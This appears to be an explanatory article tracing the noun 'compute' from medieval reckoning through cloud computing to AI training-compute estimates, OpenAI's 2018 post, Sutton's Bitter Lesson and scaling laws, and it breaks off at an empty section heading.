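# "Compute" as a noun in AI: where it came from, how it spread and what it means now

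## The noun before AI, from medieval reckoning to cloud computing

In artificial intelligence, "compute" is a noun for computing power treated as a resource that a company can measure, buy, allot to its teams or run short of. Chips carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations to train an AI model, and the number that developers can afford limits how large a model they can build and how long they can train it. People in the field therefore speak of "more compute" or "a compute budget". Cloud-computing companies used the word this way before AI developers did, and English had a noun with the same spelling, meaning a reckoning, in the fifteenth century.

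Dictionary.com illustrates the modern sense of "compute" with the words "you need a solid foundation of compute". Here "compute" is a mass noun like "water", so one can ask for less compute but not for three computes. In "compute power" and "compute server", the word modifies the noun after it, which grammarians call attributive use. English also puts verbs in that position, as in "drawbridge" and "swimsuit", so a writer can use the phrase "compute server" without thinking of "compute" as a noun. Documents with the attributive use are therefore weaker evidence for the modern noun than they seem.

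Engineers count computing work in floating-point operations. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with a string of digits and an exponent, and one addition or multiplication of two such numbers is one FLOP. The plural, FLOPs, refers to an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, refers to speed. A machine that runs at 10^12 FLOP/s for 100 seconds performs 10^14 FLOPs. Many writers spell the speed "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the quantity because only the capital S differs.

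### The old noun

Medieval scholars used the Latin word *computus* for the calculation of the church calendar, including the date of Easter. The Wordorigins.org entry *computer / compute* (2025) derives the English noun directly from *computus*, and the verb from *computare* (to calculate) by way of Norman French. The verb's first known use is in a 1579 poem by Anthony Munday about people who compute their age, and the noun is about a century older.

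The noun's first quotation comes from *The Pilgrimage of the Soul*, an English version of a French religious allegory, in a passage about whoever made "this compute, and the kalendre". Some dictionaries date the quotation to 1413 and others to 1483, probably because the translator finished in 1413 and William Caxton printed the text on 6 June 1483, according to the colophon transcribed in Caxton and Beyond's *The Pilgrimage of the Soul (Caxton)*. The Middle English Dictionary's *compot* entry quotes the same passage from a manuscript that has "compote", so 1483 is the safer date for the word in its present form.

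The noun is older still under other spellings. John Trevisa, a translator of Latin encyclopaedias and histories, wrote of the "compot" of Easter before 1387. Within about a decade he was also using the word for calculation in general, as in a passage about how ignorance fills everything if "compot" and accounts are taken away. Scottish clerks used it for more ordinary matters. The Dictionary of the Older Scottish Tongue's *Comput(e* (1937) quotes a 1531 text on the yearly "compute" of a man's bounty, which began on 22 April, and a 1581 text on customs salt left out of "this comput".

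The noun stayed in occasional use for centuries. In 1705 Bishop Thomas Wilson put his expenses at a hundred pounds "by a modest compute", and in 1776 Samuel Johnson wrote of delight that increased "past compute". The entry *Compute* in Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary (1913) marks the noun as rare and cites only the seventeenth-century writer Sir Thomas Browne. This older sense survives today mainly in the phrase "beyond compute". Throughout this history, the noun meant an act of reckoning or its result, rather than a resource that could be bought. It was often countable, so writers could refer to "a compute" or several "computes".

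### Compute-bound jobs and compute servers

Programmers have long needed a term for a job whose duration depends on the processor rather than on the devices that feed data in and out. IBM's *Elements of Run Time* (1966), a manual for people planning computer systems, called such a job "process-limited". It called a job "input/output-limited" if faster internal processing would leave the total time unchanged. In one example, an accounting machine needs 10.0 minutes to read 1,500 cards, 9.3 minutes for its additions and 13.3 minutes to print the results. Because the machine can do most of this work at the same time, the whole job takes 13.3 minutes, and a faster adding mechanism would save no time. The manual uses "compute" as a verb, explaining that a processor with its own registers can continue to compute for a while without access to main storage.

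Engineers later began to write "compute-bound" for the same idea, though it is uncertain when. *Remote UNIX*, a University of Wisconsin paper by Litzkow usually dated to 1987, describes software that ran "compute-bound jobs" on idle workstations. By then the term was ordinary enough to use in an abstract. The computer science department had about 100 MicroVAX II machines, most of them in private offices and idle for much of the day. The software found an idle machine and sent it a waiting job. When the owner returned, it saved the job's state and later resumed the work on another machine. One job accumulated 60 days of processor time over three months this way.

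Computing power was already a shared resource in this system, with a queue and rules of priority. But Litzkow called the resource "cycles", meaning the ticks of a processor's clock, and the borrowed workstations "cycle servers". He used "compute" only to describe jobs that needed many cycles.

By 1994 the word also described machines. A compute server ran calculations for other computers, much as a file server stored their files. Stockdale and Barton (1994), in *Compute Server Performance Results*, tested computers for NASA's Ames Research Center, which had until then relied on Cray supercomputers to simulate air flow. They compared single processors on about thirty demanding programs. After tuning, a Cray C90 processor ran at 460 million FLOP/s and an IBM workstation at 52 million. But the Cray processor cost $2.75 million and the workstation about $110,000, so each dollar bought nearly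 three times as much speed from IBM. A buyer who compares machines this way is pricing computing capacity separately from the machine that supplies it. Stockdale and Barton concluded that a cluster of 100 to 200 workstations might be a practical alternative to a traditional supercomputer.

The report also uses "flops" for both a speed and a number of operations. In the abstract, "FLOPS" is a speed, and the Cray delivers 460 million of them. In the section on method, "twenty percent of the flops in the suite" come from programs that need little memory, so the word there must mean operations. Elsewhere Stockdale and Barton give the speed of NASA's main supercomputer in "flops per second", which again makes sense only if "flops" are operations, since a speed per second would be an acceleration.

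### Speed multiplied by time

Meanwhile, physicists were measuring computing work in a unit independent of any particular machine. Quantum chromodynamics (QCD) is the theory of the force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. To calculate with it, researchers replace continuous space and time with a grid of points called the lattice. These calculations required so much computing that research groups had to plan them years ahead, for computers that did not yet exist.

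In a 1999 lecture, *Future Perspectives in Lattice Field Theory*, Sachrajda compared several groups' plans in "Tflops-months" and "Tflops-years", where one Tflops is 10^12 floating-point operations per second. The CP-PACS collaboration expected one large calculation to take 409 days on a machine of 4,096 processors, each running at 32 billion operations per second. The machine's total speed would be 131 Tflops, and running it for 409 days comes to 147 Tflops-years, which Sachrajda's table rounds to 150. Two other estimates for a similar calculation were 13 and 2.5 Tflops-years. The lowest assumed a way of representing quarks that, in Sachrajda's judgement, needed at least ten times less computation. With a common unit, researchers could see how far apart the estimates were and argue about the reasons.

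Sachrajda still called these figures estimates of "time". Lüscher (2002), in *Lattice QCD*, defined the Tflops year outright as a number of operations: those that a computer with a sustained speed of 1 Tflops performs in one year of running. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so

1 Tflops year = 10^12 operations per second × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 3.15 × 10^19 operations.

This is 0.365 of a petaflop/s-day, the unit OpenAI used for the same purpose in its 2018 post "AI and Compute". The word "sustained" matters in the definition because real programs seldom reach a machine's advertised speed. In the NASA tests, the Cray processor achieved almost half its theoretical peak and the IBM workstation about a fifth.

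Lüscher used the unit in a rule of thumb for the cost of one statistically independent sample of the quark and gluon fields:

operations per sample ≈ 3.3 × (140 MeV / m)^6 × (L / 3 fm)^5 × (0.1 fm / a)^7 Tflops years.

Here m is the mass of the pion, a light particle made of quarks, in the simulation, L is the width of the lattice, and a is the distance between neighbouring points. With all three at the formula's reference values, one sample takes 3.3 Tflops years, or about 10^20 operations. Halving the distance between points multiplies the number of operations by 2^7, or 128. The scaling laws of later AI research also relate the design of a calculation to its total number of operations, but unlike this formula, they predict how good a model will be.

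By 2002, physicists had a close counterpart to what AI researchers now call training compute, the total number of operations in a training run, but they did not yet use the noun "compute". Lüscher wrote of "computer time" and "computer resources", and Sachrajda of "computing resources".

### Amazon's "compute" in quotation marks

Amazon Web Services (2006), the retailer's computing subsidiary, used the bare noun in a product notice of 24 August 2006 introducing the Elastic Compute Cloud, or EC2. Customers use EC2 to rent computers in Amazon's data centres over the internet. The company already rented out storage under the name S3, and it wrote that just as S3 enables storage in the cloud, EC2 "enables 'compute' in the cloud".

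The comparison with storage explains why Amazon used "compute" as a noun. "Storage" is a mass noun for a capacity that customers can rent by the amount, and Amazon needed a matching noun. The same notice uses "computing" in "web-scale computing" and "the economics of computing", but that word names an activity or a whole industry. "Computers" would have been misleading, because the customer does not choose or own any particular machine. Amazon put quotation marks around "compute" only where it stands alone as a noun, and left them off in "resizable compute capacity".

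Customers could add servers within minutes, give them up again and pay only for the capacity they used. About a year later, Datamation reported that the smallest virtual machine, a share of a physical computer that behaves like a separate one, cost $0.10 for each hour or part of an hour, and the largest cost $0.80. At ten cents an hour, 100 machines for one hour cost $10, the same as one machine for 100 hours. A customer whose job divides into independent pieces can therefore get the result a hundred times sooner for the same money, which is hardly possible for someone who has to buy the machines.

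Amazon also had to specify how much computing capacity a customer got for an hour, since its data centres held different kinds of chip. It introduced the "EC2 compute unit", equal to the capacity of a 1.0 to 1.2 GHz Opteron or Xeon processor of 2007. The smallest machine had one unit and the largest had eight, so both cost ten cents per unit per hour. The unit is a rate, like the Tflops, and a customer has to multiply it by time to get an amount of work. But it is defined by comparison with certain chips rather than by a count of operations, and the top of the 1.0 to 1.2 GHz range is 20 per cent above the bottom.

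In the 2024 blog post *What is Compute?*, the digital-humanities scholar David Berry treats this kind of standard unit as the essence of the modern term. He describes compute as "an abstract unit of computation" to which cloud companies attach a price. Once a provider measures different machines in the same unit, customers can treat an hour on one as interchangeable with an hour on another, and processing power becomes a commodity. Berry argues that because few companies can afford to build data centres on the necessary scale, those that do can charge a kind of rent. He suggests a publicly owned supplier as one remedy.

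The account fits Amazon's price list well but is less convincing as a description of how anyone measures compute. Berry offers an illustrative formula that adds processor cores, gigabytes of memory, storage operations per second and network speed, then multiplies the sum by hours. A day's work on an eight-core machine comes to 13,968 "compute units", of which 12,000 come from storage operations and 192 from processor cores. The total depends almost entirely on the scale chosen for each ingredient. The accompanying price formula puts the day's work at nearly $50,000, whereas a day on Amazon's largest machine in 2007, with four virtual cores, cost $19.20. Cloud companies avoid the problem by selling fixed bundles of processor, memory and storage at a set price, so they can price compute without having a single physical measure of it.

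### Revival or shortening

It seems unlikely that engineers revived the old noun to create the modern one, although the spelling is the same and "beyond compute" kept the old noun in dictionaries. The old noun meant a reckoning and was often countable, while the modern one means a capacity and has no ordinary plural. Lexicographers also already marked the old noun as rare in 1913, so people naming a server product probably did not have it in mind.

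More likely, speakers shortened phrases such as "compute power" and "compute capacity", much as "mobile phone" became "mobile". The computing industry already used those phrases with the right meaning, and continued to use them after Amazon's notice. In the Datamation article, an industry analyst remarks that databases need "a lot of compute power", which becomes the modern usage, "a lot of compute", when the last word is dropped. TITiPI's *Compute*, an entry in a glossary on digital infrastructure, instead describes a change "from verb to noun" that coincided with the rise of cloud services. This is a plausible account of when the noun spread, but as an explanation of its origin it leaves out the medieval noun and the decades in which engineers used "compute" before other nouns.

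Amazon put quotation marks around "compute" alone but not around "compute capacity", which suggests that the noun was shortened from longer phrases like this one. But writers also put quotation marks around established jargon, and Amazon may have been introducing outsiders to a noun its engineers already used. The marks may equally have pointed to the word in the product's name. If a data-centre document from the 1990s used "compute" as a noun without quotation marks, it would show that Amazon did not coin the noun. The noun could still have come from shortening, since the longer phrases were also in use by then.

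## OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute"

AI researchers seem to have adopted the bare noun "compute" about a decade after Amazon's notice. In the mid-2010s they often wrote "computing power" or "hardware" where later writers would write "compute". For example, *Exponentially Increasing the Capacity-to-Computation Ratio for Conditional Computation in Deep Learning* (2014), a paper on enlarging neural networks without a matching rise in computation, argues that with a hundred or a thousand times more "computing power", researchers could train correspondingly larger models on larger datasets.

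*Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) described a speech recogniser developed at the Chinese company Baidu and attributed its gains to the design of the model, large labelled datasets and "computational scale". The paper uses "compute" in front of other nouns, as in "compute nodes" and "compute latency". *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), by another Baidu team, also referred to "computational scale", and to "data and compute requirements".

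### The noun in OpenAI's emails

Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit AI laboratory. Musk later sued it, and many of its early emails became public, including those in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and leading researcher, worried about an unscrupulous developer with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". GeekWire reported that in late August Sam Altman told Musk about a "$50 million compute donation" from Microsoft. On 16 September Altman summarised the terms as "$60MM of compute for $10MM".

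Here "compute" is a noun on its own, with a price and without quotation marks. Altman was discussing a cloud contract, so he was using the word as Amazon had ten years earlier. The word may have reached OpenAI through such deals, but two emails about a contract cannot show whether its researchers were already using it among themselves.

By the summer of 2017, Sutskever was using "compute" as a noun. An update he sent to Musk on 12 June, later published by OpenAI (2024), has a section headed "Compute". Sutskever wrote that a laboratory could use compute to run one big experiment quickly or many experiments in parallel, and that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Musk used the longer phrase "compute power" in his reply the next day. In July Sutskever wrote that a planned chip could put OpenAI "on an almost equal footing with Google on compute", in a paragraph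 about gaining a "hardware advantage". In that passage, "compute" refers to what a laboratory gets from the hardware it buys.

The sums of money involved were growing too. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat leading human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2. A few weeks later, according to PC Gamer, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive that the five-on-five game would need "huge amounts of compute", worth perhaps $300 million at list prices.

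### The compute used to train one model

Dario Amodei, by then at OpenAI, and Danny Hernandez published OpenAI's *AI and compute* on 16 May 2018. They named better algorithms, data, and the compute available for training as three drivers of progress in AI. Amodei and the Baidu team had listed nearly the same three in 2015, but with "computational scale" instead of "compute".

Amodei and Hernandez's main argument for studying compute was that it is easy to measure. Arithmetic operations can be counted, whereas new ideas have no natural unit and datasets of images, text and games are hard to compare. They also thought that more compute led fairly predictably to better performance, at least within many existing areas of research. They gave little evidence for this in the post, and the scaling laws that tested it came later. They accepted that using a lot of compute sometimes only exposes an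 algorithm's weaknesses, and that researchers still made important discoveries with modest amounts.

Amodei and Hernandez chose to count the compute used to train a single model, which they thought was the number most likely to track how powerful the best models are. The speed of a single chip is a poor guide to this because a developer can use one chip or thousands. The capacity of the largest data centre is also a poor guide, because its owner may divide it among many unrelated jobs. Sutskever's update had drawn a similar distinction between one large experiment and many small ones. The distinction matters because only a limited number of chips can usefully work on the same model at once, and researchers were raising that limit.

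This choice made "compute" a count of operations already performed. But Amodei and Hernandez also wrote of "total bulk compute", meaning capacity, and observed that most neural-network compute still went to inference, the running of models after training. This supported their forecast, since companies that owned chips for inference could switch some of them to training.

### The petaflop/s-day and two ways to estimate it

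Their unit was the petaflop/s-day, the work done at 10^15 operations per second for one day:

1 petaflop/s-day = 10^15 operations per second × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

OpenAI rounded this to 10^20 operations. Like the physicists' Tflops year, the unit multiplies a rate by a time, and OpenAI compared it to the kilowatt-hour. Amodei and Hernandez counted additions and multiplications as separate operations and ignored numerical precision. A low-precision operation therefore counts as much as a high-precision one, although chips can usually do it faster. They acknowledged that this makes "FLOP" a slight misnomer, because some of the operations may not be floating-point.

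Few papers at the time stated their training compute, so it had to be estimated. Where a paper described the model in enough detail, Amodei and Hernandez counted operations:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × training examples × epochs.

In a forward pass, the network processes one example and produces an answer. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to adjust each of the network's internal numbers to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the formula multiplies by three to cover both passes. An epoch is one complete run through the dataset.

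AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Sutskever had helped to create, won a major competition in September 2012. Its training covered 1.2 million images 90 times. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiply-add pairs, or twice that many operations:

0.75 × 10^9 × 2 × 3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10^17 operations.

OpenAI's own total is slightly lower, at 4.7 × 10^17 operations or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days, presumably because it started from unrounded inputs.

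Where a paper lacked these details, Amodei and Hernandez worked from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real job achieves. Chips lose time while they wait for data or for one another, and OpenAI usually assumed 33 per cent for GPUs and 17 per cent for ordinary processors. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 × 10^-3 petaflop/s:

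2 × 1.58 × 10^-3 × 5.5 × 0.33 ≈ 0.0057 petaflop/s-days.

OpenAI rounded the answer to 0.0058, or 5.0 × 10^17 operations, within about 7 per cent of the direct count. The published working also repeats the old confusion between speed and quantity, because "PF" means a chip's speed at the start of the calculation and a number of operations at the end.

OpenAI published both estimates for four other systems: the translation program Seq2Seq, the image recogniser VGG, Deep Speech 2, and a Google project in neural architecture search, which uses one program to design others.

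| System | Counting operations (petaflop/s-days) | Chip time (petaflop/s-days) | Chip-time estimate divided by count |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0054 | 0.0058 | 1.07 |
| Seq2Seq | 0.085 | 0.093 | 1.09 |
| VGG | 0.098 | 0.12 | 1.22 |
| Deep Speech 2 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Neural architecture search | 22 | 31 | 1.41 |

For Deep Speech 2, OpenAI assumed 50 per cent utilisation, as Amodei and colleagues had reported in 2015. They had also written that training one model took "tens of exaFLOPs" (an exaFLOP is 10^18 operations). The direct count comes to 26 exaFLOPs.

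Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be right within a factor of two to three, and the table suggests that they usually were. Some estimates were much rougher. For example, Google's production translation system had trained on 100 to 1,000 times more data than the version in its paper, but for one epoch instead of ten. They therefore had to multiply the paper's figure by between 10 and 100, and chose the geometric mean, about 32.

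### A 300,000-fold rise

"AI and Compute" found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. It measured that growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

The 300,000-fold rise is consistent with OpenAI's doubling time. It amounts to about 18.2 doublings in the 61 months between AlexNet's competition in September 2012 and the AlphaGo Zero paper in October 2017, or one every 3.35 months. This comparison is a useful check because OpenAI took its doubling time from a line fitted to all the systems, not from the two endpoints. The stated error has little effect over so large a range. If the AlexNet estimate were three times too high and the AlphaGo Zero estimate three times too low, or the reverse, the doubling time would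 still be between 2.9 and 4.1 months.

The first version of the post had slightly different numbers. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, quoted a doubling time of 3.5 months from it. The graph's caption gave 3.43 months, so the "3.5" was probably a rounding error. OpenAI also changed its comparison with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The original text used a doubling time of 18 months, which would have produced a 12-fold rise, and the corrected text uses two years and a sevenfold rise. With a two-year doubling time, a sevenfold rise takes about 67 months, which is close to the time between AlexNet and the post. The rise over the 61 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have been closer to sixfold.

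In November 2019 OpenAI added older results to the post, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. It now described two eras, with training compute doubling about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, and every 3.4 months afterwards. The periods of lost funding and enthusiasm known as "AI winters" had little visible effect on the earlier trend. The older estimates are less certain, and OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude.

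### How long the growth could last

Amodei and Hernandez attributed the rise partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, while the large ones of the next two years used 10 to 100. Limits on spending would eventually slow the trend, but they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that this would happen soon.

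Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long the trend could last. Compute that doubles every 3.5 months grows tenfold in just under a year, while the price of a given amount of compute was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, from a starting point of perhaps $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. A technology company able to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years, and a US government willing to spend $200 billion, or 1 per cent of national income, in five to six. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add three or four years, so the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

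Carey's calculation has a small error: it uses the number of years per tenfold increase instead of the number of tenfold increases per year. With this corrected, costs rise tenfold every 1.05 to 1.3 years and the limits arrive a few months sooner. The argument is otherwise sound, but it gives only an upper bound on how long the trend could last, and the trend ended well before then. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2021 analysis by Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had needed only 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, a record model in May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, would have needed about 550 times as much as AlphaGo Zero.

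### Why later estimates are lower

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 notable systems, compared with 15 in OpenAI's original trend, and found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022. Their figure differs from OpenAI's mainly because they covered a longer period, not because they used a larger sample. When they restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to DeepMind's AlphaZero in December 2017, they had 31 systems and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.8 to 6.2, so OpenAI's estimate was about right for the period it covered.

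From December 2017 to February 2022 they found a doubling time of 4.5 months, so growth looks faster in each part than in the whole. This is possible because the fitted lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at about 10^21 operations, and the later one starts about twenty times lower. OpenAI's period ended with a few extremely large game-playing systems, which pulled up the end of the earlier line.

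Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or companies may have started a separate line of very expensive projects in late 2015 while ordinary models kept growing at their usual pace. They preferred the second explanation because these projects seemed to have much larger budgets than earlier work, but said they were not confident that the two trends were separate.

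The research group Epoch AI continued this work with data up to May 2024. Two versions of AlphaGo distorted the trend for the largest models. They were unusual in machine learning because most of their compute went on simulating games to generate training data. Even without them, growth among the ten largest models slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggested that early experiments could grow quickly because they needed little of the hardware already available. Beyond about 10^22 operations, developers needed large dedicated clusters.

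The latest figure comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months.

| Estimate | Systems | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 large, well-known results | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 31 notable systems | 2012–2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5-fold |
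| Sevilla and colleagues | 93 notable systems | 2012–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Epoch AI | leading language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Comparing AlexNet with Grok 4 gives a similar doubling time. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is roughly a billion times AlexNet's total, or 30 doublings in 154 months (one every 5.1 months).

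The slower rate also helps to explain how developers kept paying. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. At this pace of chip improvement, the price of a given level of performance falls tenfold in just under six years, well within the range that Carey assumed. But training costs now take about 1.8 years to rise tenfold, longer than in Carey's forecast. Better utilisation has contributed little, rising only about 1.1-fold a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures.

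### Billions of dollars for compute

In March 2019, ten months after the post, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company within the nonprofit that could take money from investors but limited their returns. In its 2024 account of the dispute with Musk, OpenAI traced its need for capital to early 2017, when its research showed that it would need "billions of dollars for the compute" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with a broad, human-like range of abilities. In another 2024 retrospective, OpenAI mentioned "vast quantities of compute" and a need for billions of dollars a year.

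In an email of July 2017, Sutskever had predicted that the goal would take less than $10 billion "in hardware". The later accounts call the same expense "compute", which suits them better because it covers capacity rented from a cloud company as well as chips that OpenAI might buy.

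## Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" and the scaling papers

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known argument for putting more compute into AI, appeared on 13 March 2019, ten months after OpenAI's post. It uses "computation" 15 times and never uses "compute", even as a verb. Its author, Richard Sutton, is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards.

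Sutton often used "computation" where later writers would use "compute". He meant a resource when he wrote that "massively more computation inevitably becomes available", but an activity when he wrote that statistical speech recognisers "did much more computation". The noun "compute" refers to the resource and not the activity, which may be one reason people who discuss budgets came to prefer it.

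### The argument and its four cases

Sutton observed that the cost of a unit of computation falls exponentially, so researchers can afford far more computation every few years. A single project is usually too short for them to notice the change, so they work as if the amount were fixed. On that assumption, almost the only way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem, such as the principles of good chess play. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. Later, progress levels off, partly because the added knowledge complicates the program and makes it harder to benefit from more computation. By then computation is much cheaper, and a general method that can use it overtakes the specialised one.

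Sutton named search and learning as two general methods that keep improving with more computation. In search, a program examines many possible courses of action, and in learning, it adjusts itself to data or experience. He accepted that researchers could in principle combine these methods with human knowledge, but thought that time spent on either approach left less for the other.

Sutton gave four examples. In chess, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching deeply through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search, but programs succeeded some 20 years after Deep Blue by combining search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge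 of words, sounds and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later relied even less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, then abandoned them for neural networks with much less built-in knowledge. All four are successes chosen in hindsight, so they don't show how often the pattern fails.

### Objections from chess, vision and physics

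Even the chess example only partly supports Sutton's argument. Deep Blue evaluated up to about 200 million positions per second, but Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay that it scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on expert knowledge. One feature gave a rook partial credit for a file blocked by a pawn if that pawn might soon capture another pawn and clear the file. Deep Blue's developers thought this feature was critical in the second game against Kasparov.

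Nielsen considers AlphaZero better evidence for Sutton, because it learned chess from the rules alone. But he guesses that its method would have lost badly to Deep Blue if someone had tried it in 1997. Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win therefore does little to help a researcher choose a method for the next five or ten years. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) points out that Stockfish, the strongest chess program since 2020, is not a purely general method. But Stockfish combines search with a neural network, so it relies on both methods Sutton favours.

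The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019). He too wrote "computation" and "computer power" rather than "compute". His main objection was that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different places. For example, people design convolutional networks to apply the same small filters across a whole image, so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. Brooks thought that learning this from examples would take many orders of magnitude more computation. People also label the training images, which he considered another way of building knowledge in.

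Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision networks still build in, so they disagreed partly about how much built-in structure is too much. The objection about labels is somewhat weaker now, because language models learn mostly from unlabeled text.

Brooks also warned that only very large companies could afford to train many of the new networks, and that computation on a single chip might soon take twenty years to double instead of one. The warning about budgets has held up better. According to Epoch AI's figures, training costs have risen much faster than chip performance per dollar, so higher spending explains more of the recent growth in training compute than the cheaper computation Sutton pointed to.

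Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, used the noun in the title of his April 2019 response to Sutton, "Do we still need models or just more data and compute?" He argued that built-in knowledge matters little when data are plentiful but much more when they are scarce. The description of a TWIML AI podcast interview with him, *Gauge Equivariant CNNs, Generative Models, and the Future of AI*, also mentions "the relative importance of models, data and compute".

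Physics offers some support for Welling. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory are almost hopeless for standard deep learning unless researchers build in the symmetries. Sutton had listed symmetries among the things researchers should not build in, but his argument is less convincing against these symmetries, which are exact laws, than against people's guesses about their own thinking, which most of his examples concern.

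The evidence from reinforcement learning, Sutton's own field, supports him more. The encyclopaedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study in which general techniques for stabilising training clearly outperformed improvements specific to reinforcement learning.

### Sutton on language models

Many people have used the essay to justify ever larger language models, but Sutton doubts that these models fit it. In Patel's September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that they are "a way of using massive computation", but said that they also contain a great deal of human knowledge, because people wrote the text they learn from. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. His point about human knowledge is close to Brooks's view that training data can be a form of built-in knowledge.

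The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience afterwards. Sutton replied that this was possible in principle, but that in practice researchers have always become locked into the approach based on human knowledge. He also called the bitter lesson an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. In August 2026, according to The Next Web, he criticised synthetic data (training text that other models write) and again recommended learning from experience.

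Patel described language models as a way to pour "ungodly amounts of compute" into learning about the world. When he later summed up the lesson, he said that hand-tuning by researchers "scales much worse than compute". Sutton answered "Yep", but he himself used only "computation" and "computer power".

Other writers also replaced Sutton's "computation" with "compute". KDnuggets published an article about the essay titled *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), and Nielsen calls Sutton's position the "MOAR Compute" approach. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on simulating atoms, attributes to Sutton a preference for "compute-enabled general methods". Sutton's phrase was "general methods that leverage computation".

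### Compute as a variable

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues gave the noun a mathematical symbol in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They trained many language models at OpenAI to find out how performance depends on the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers in a network), the size of the dataset D in tokens (words or pieces of words), and "the amount of compute C used for training". Dario Amodei, who had co-written "AI and Compute", also co-wrote this paper. In the introduction, they also use the older phrase, "the computing power used to train" models.

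For a model that reads each token once, their estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

In the forward pass, each parameter is used in about two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about twice as many, or four, for a total of six. This is OpenAI's 2018 method of counting operations, with a forward pass taken as 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters. Regulators later adopted the same formula.

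The estimate leaves out some of the computation in attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, because that computation depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. For GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, including it would add about 5 per cent to the estimate.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 operations.

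*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses a more exact parameter count of 174.6 billion and calculates that training the model took 3.14 × 10^23 operations, or 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The calculation is in an appendix headed "Total Compute Used to Train Language Models".

Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. When they divided compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to C^-0.05. Doubling the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 3.4 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. The relationship is still regular enough for planning.

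*Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) qualifies Sutton's claim because of these diminishing returns, with each further step down in loss requiring about ten times as much compute and data. It also notes that nobody knows how a fall in loss translates into the abilities people care about.

### The best split of a fixed budget

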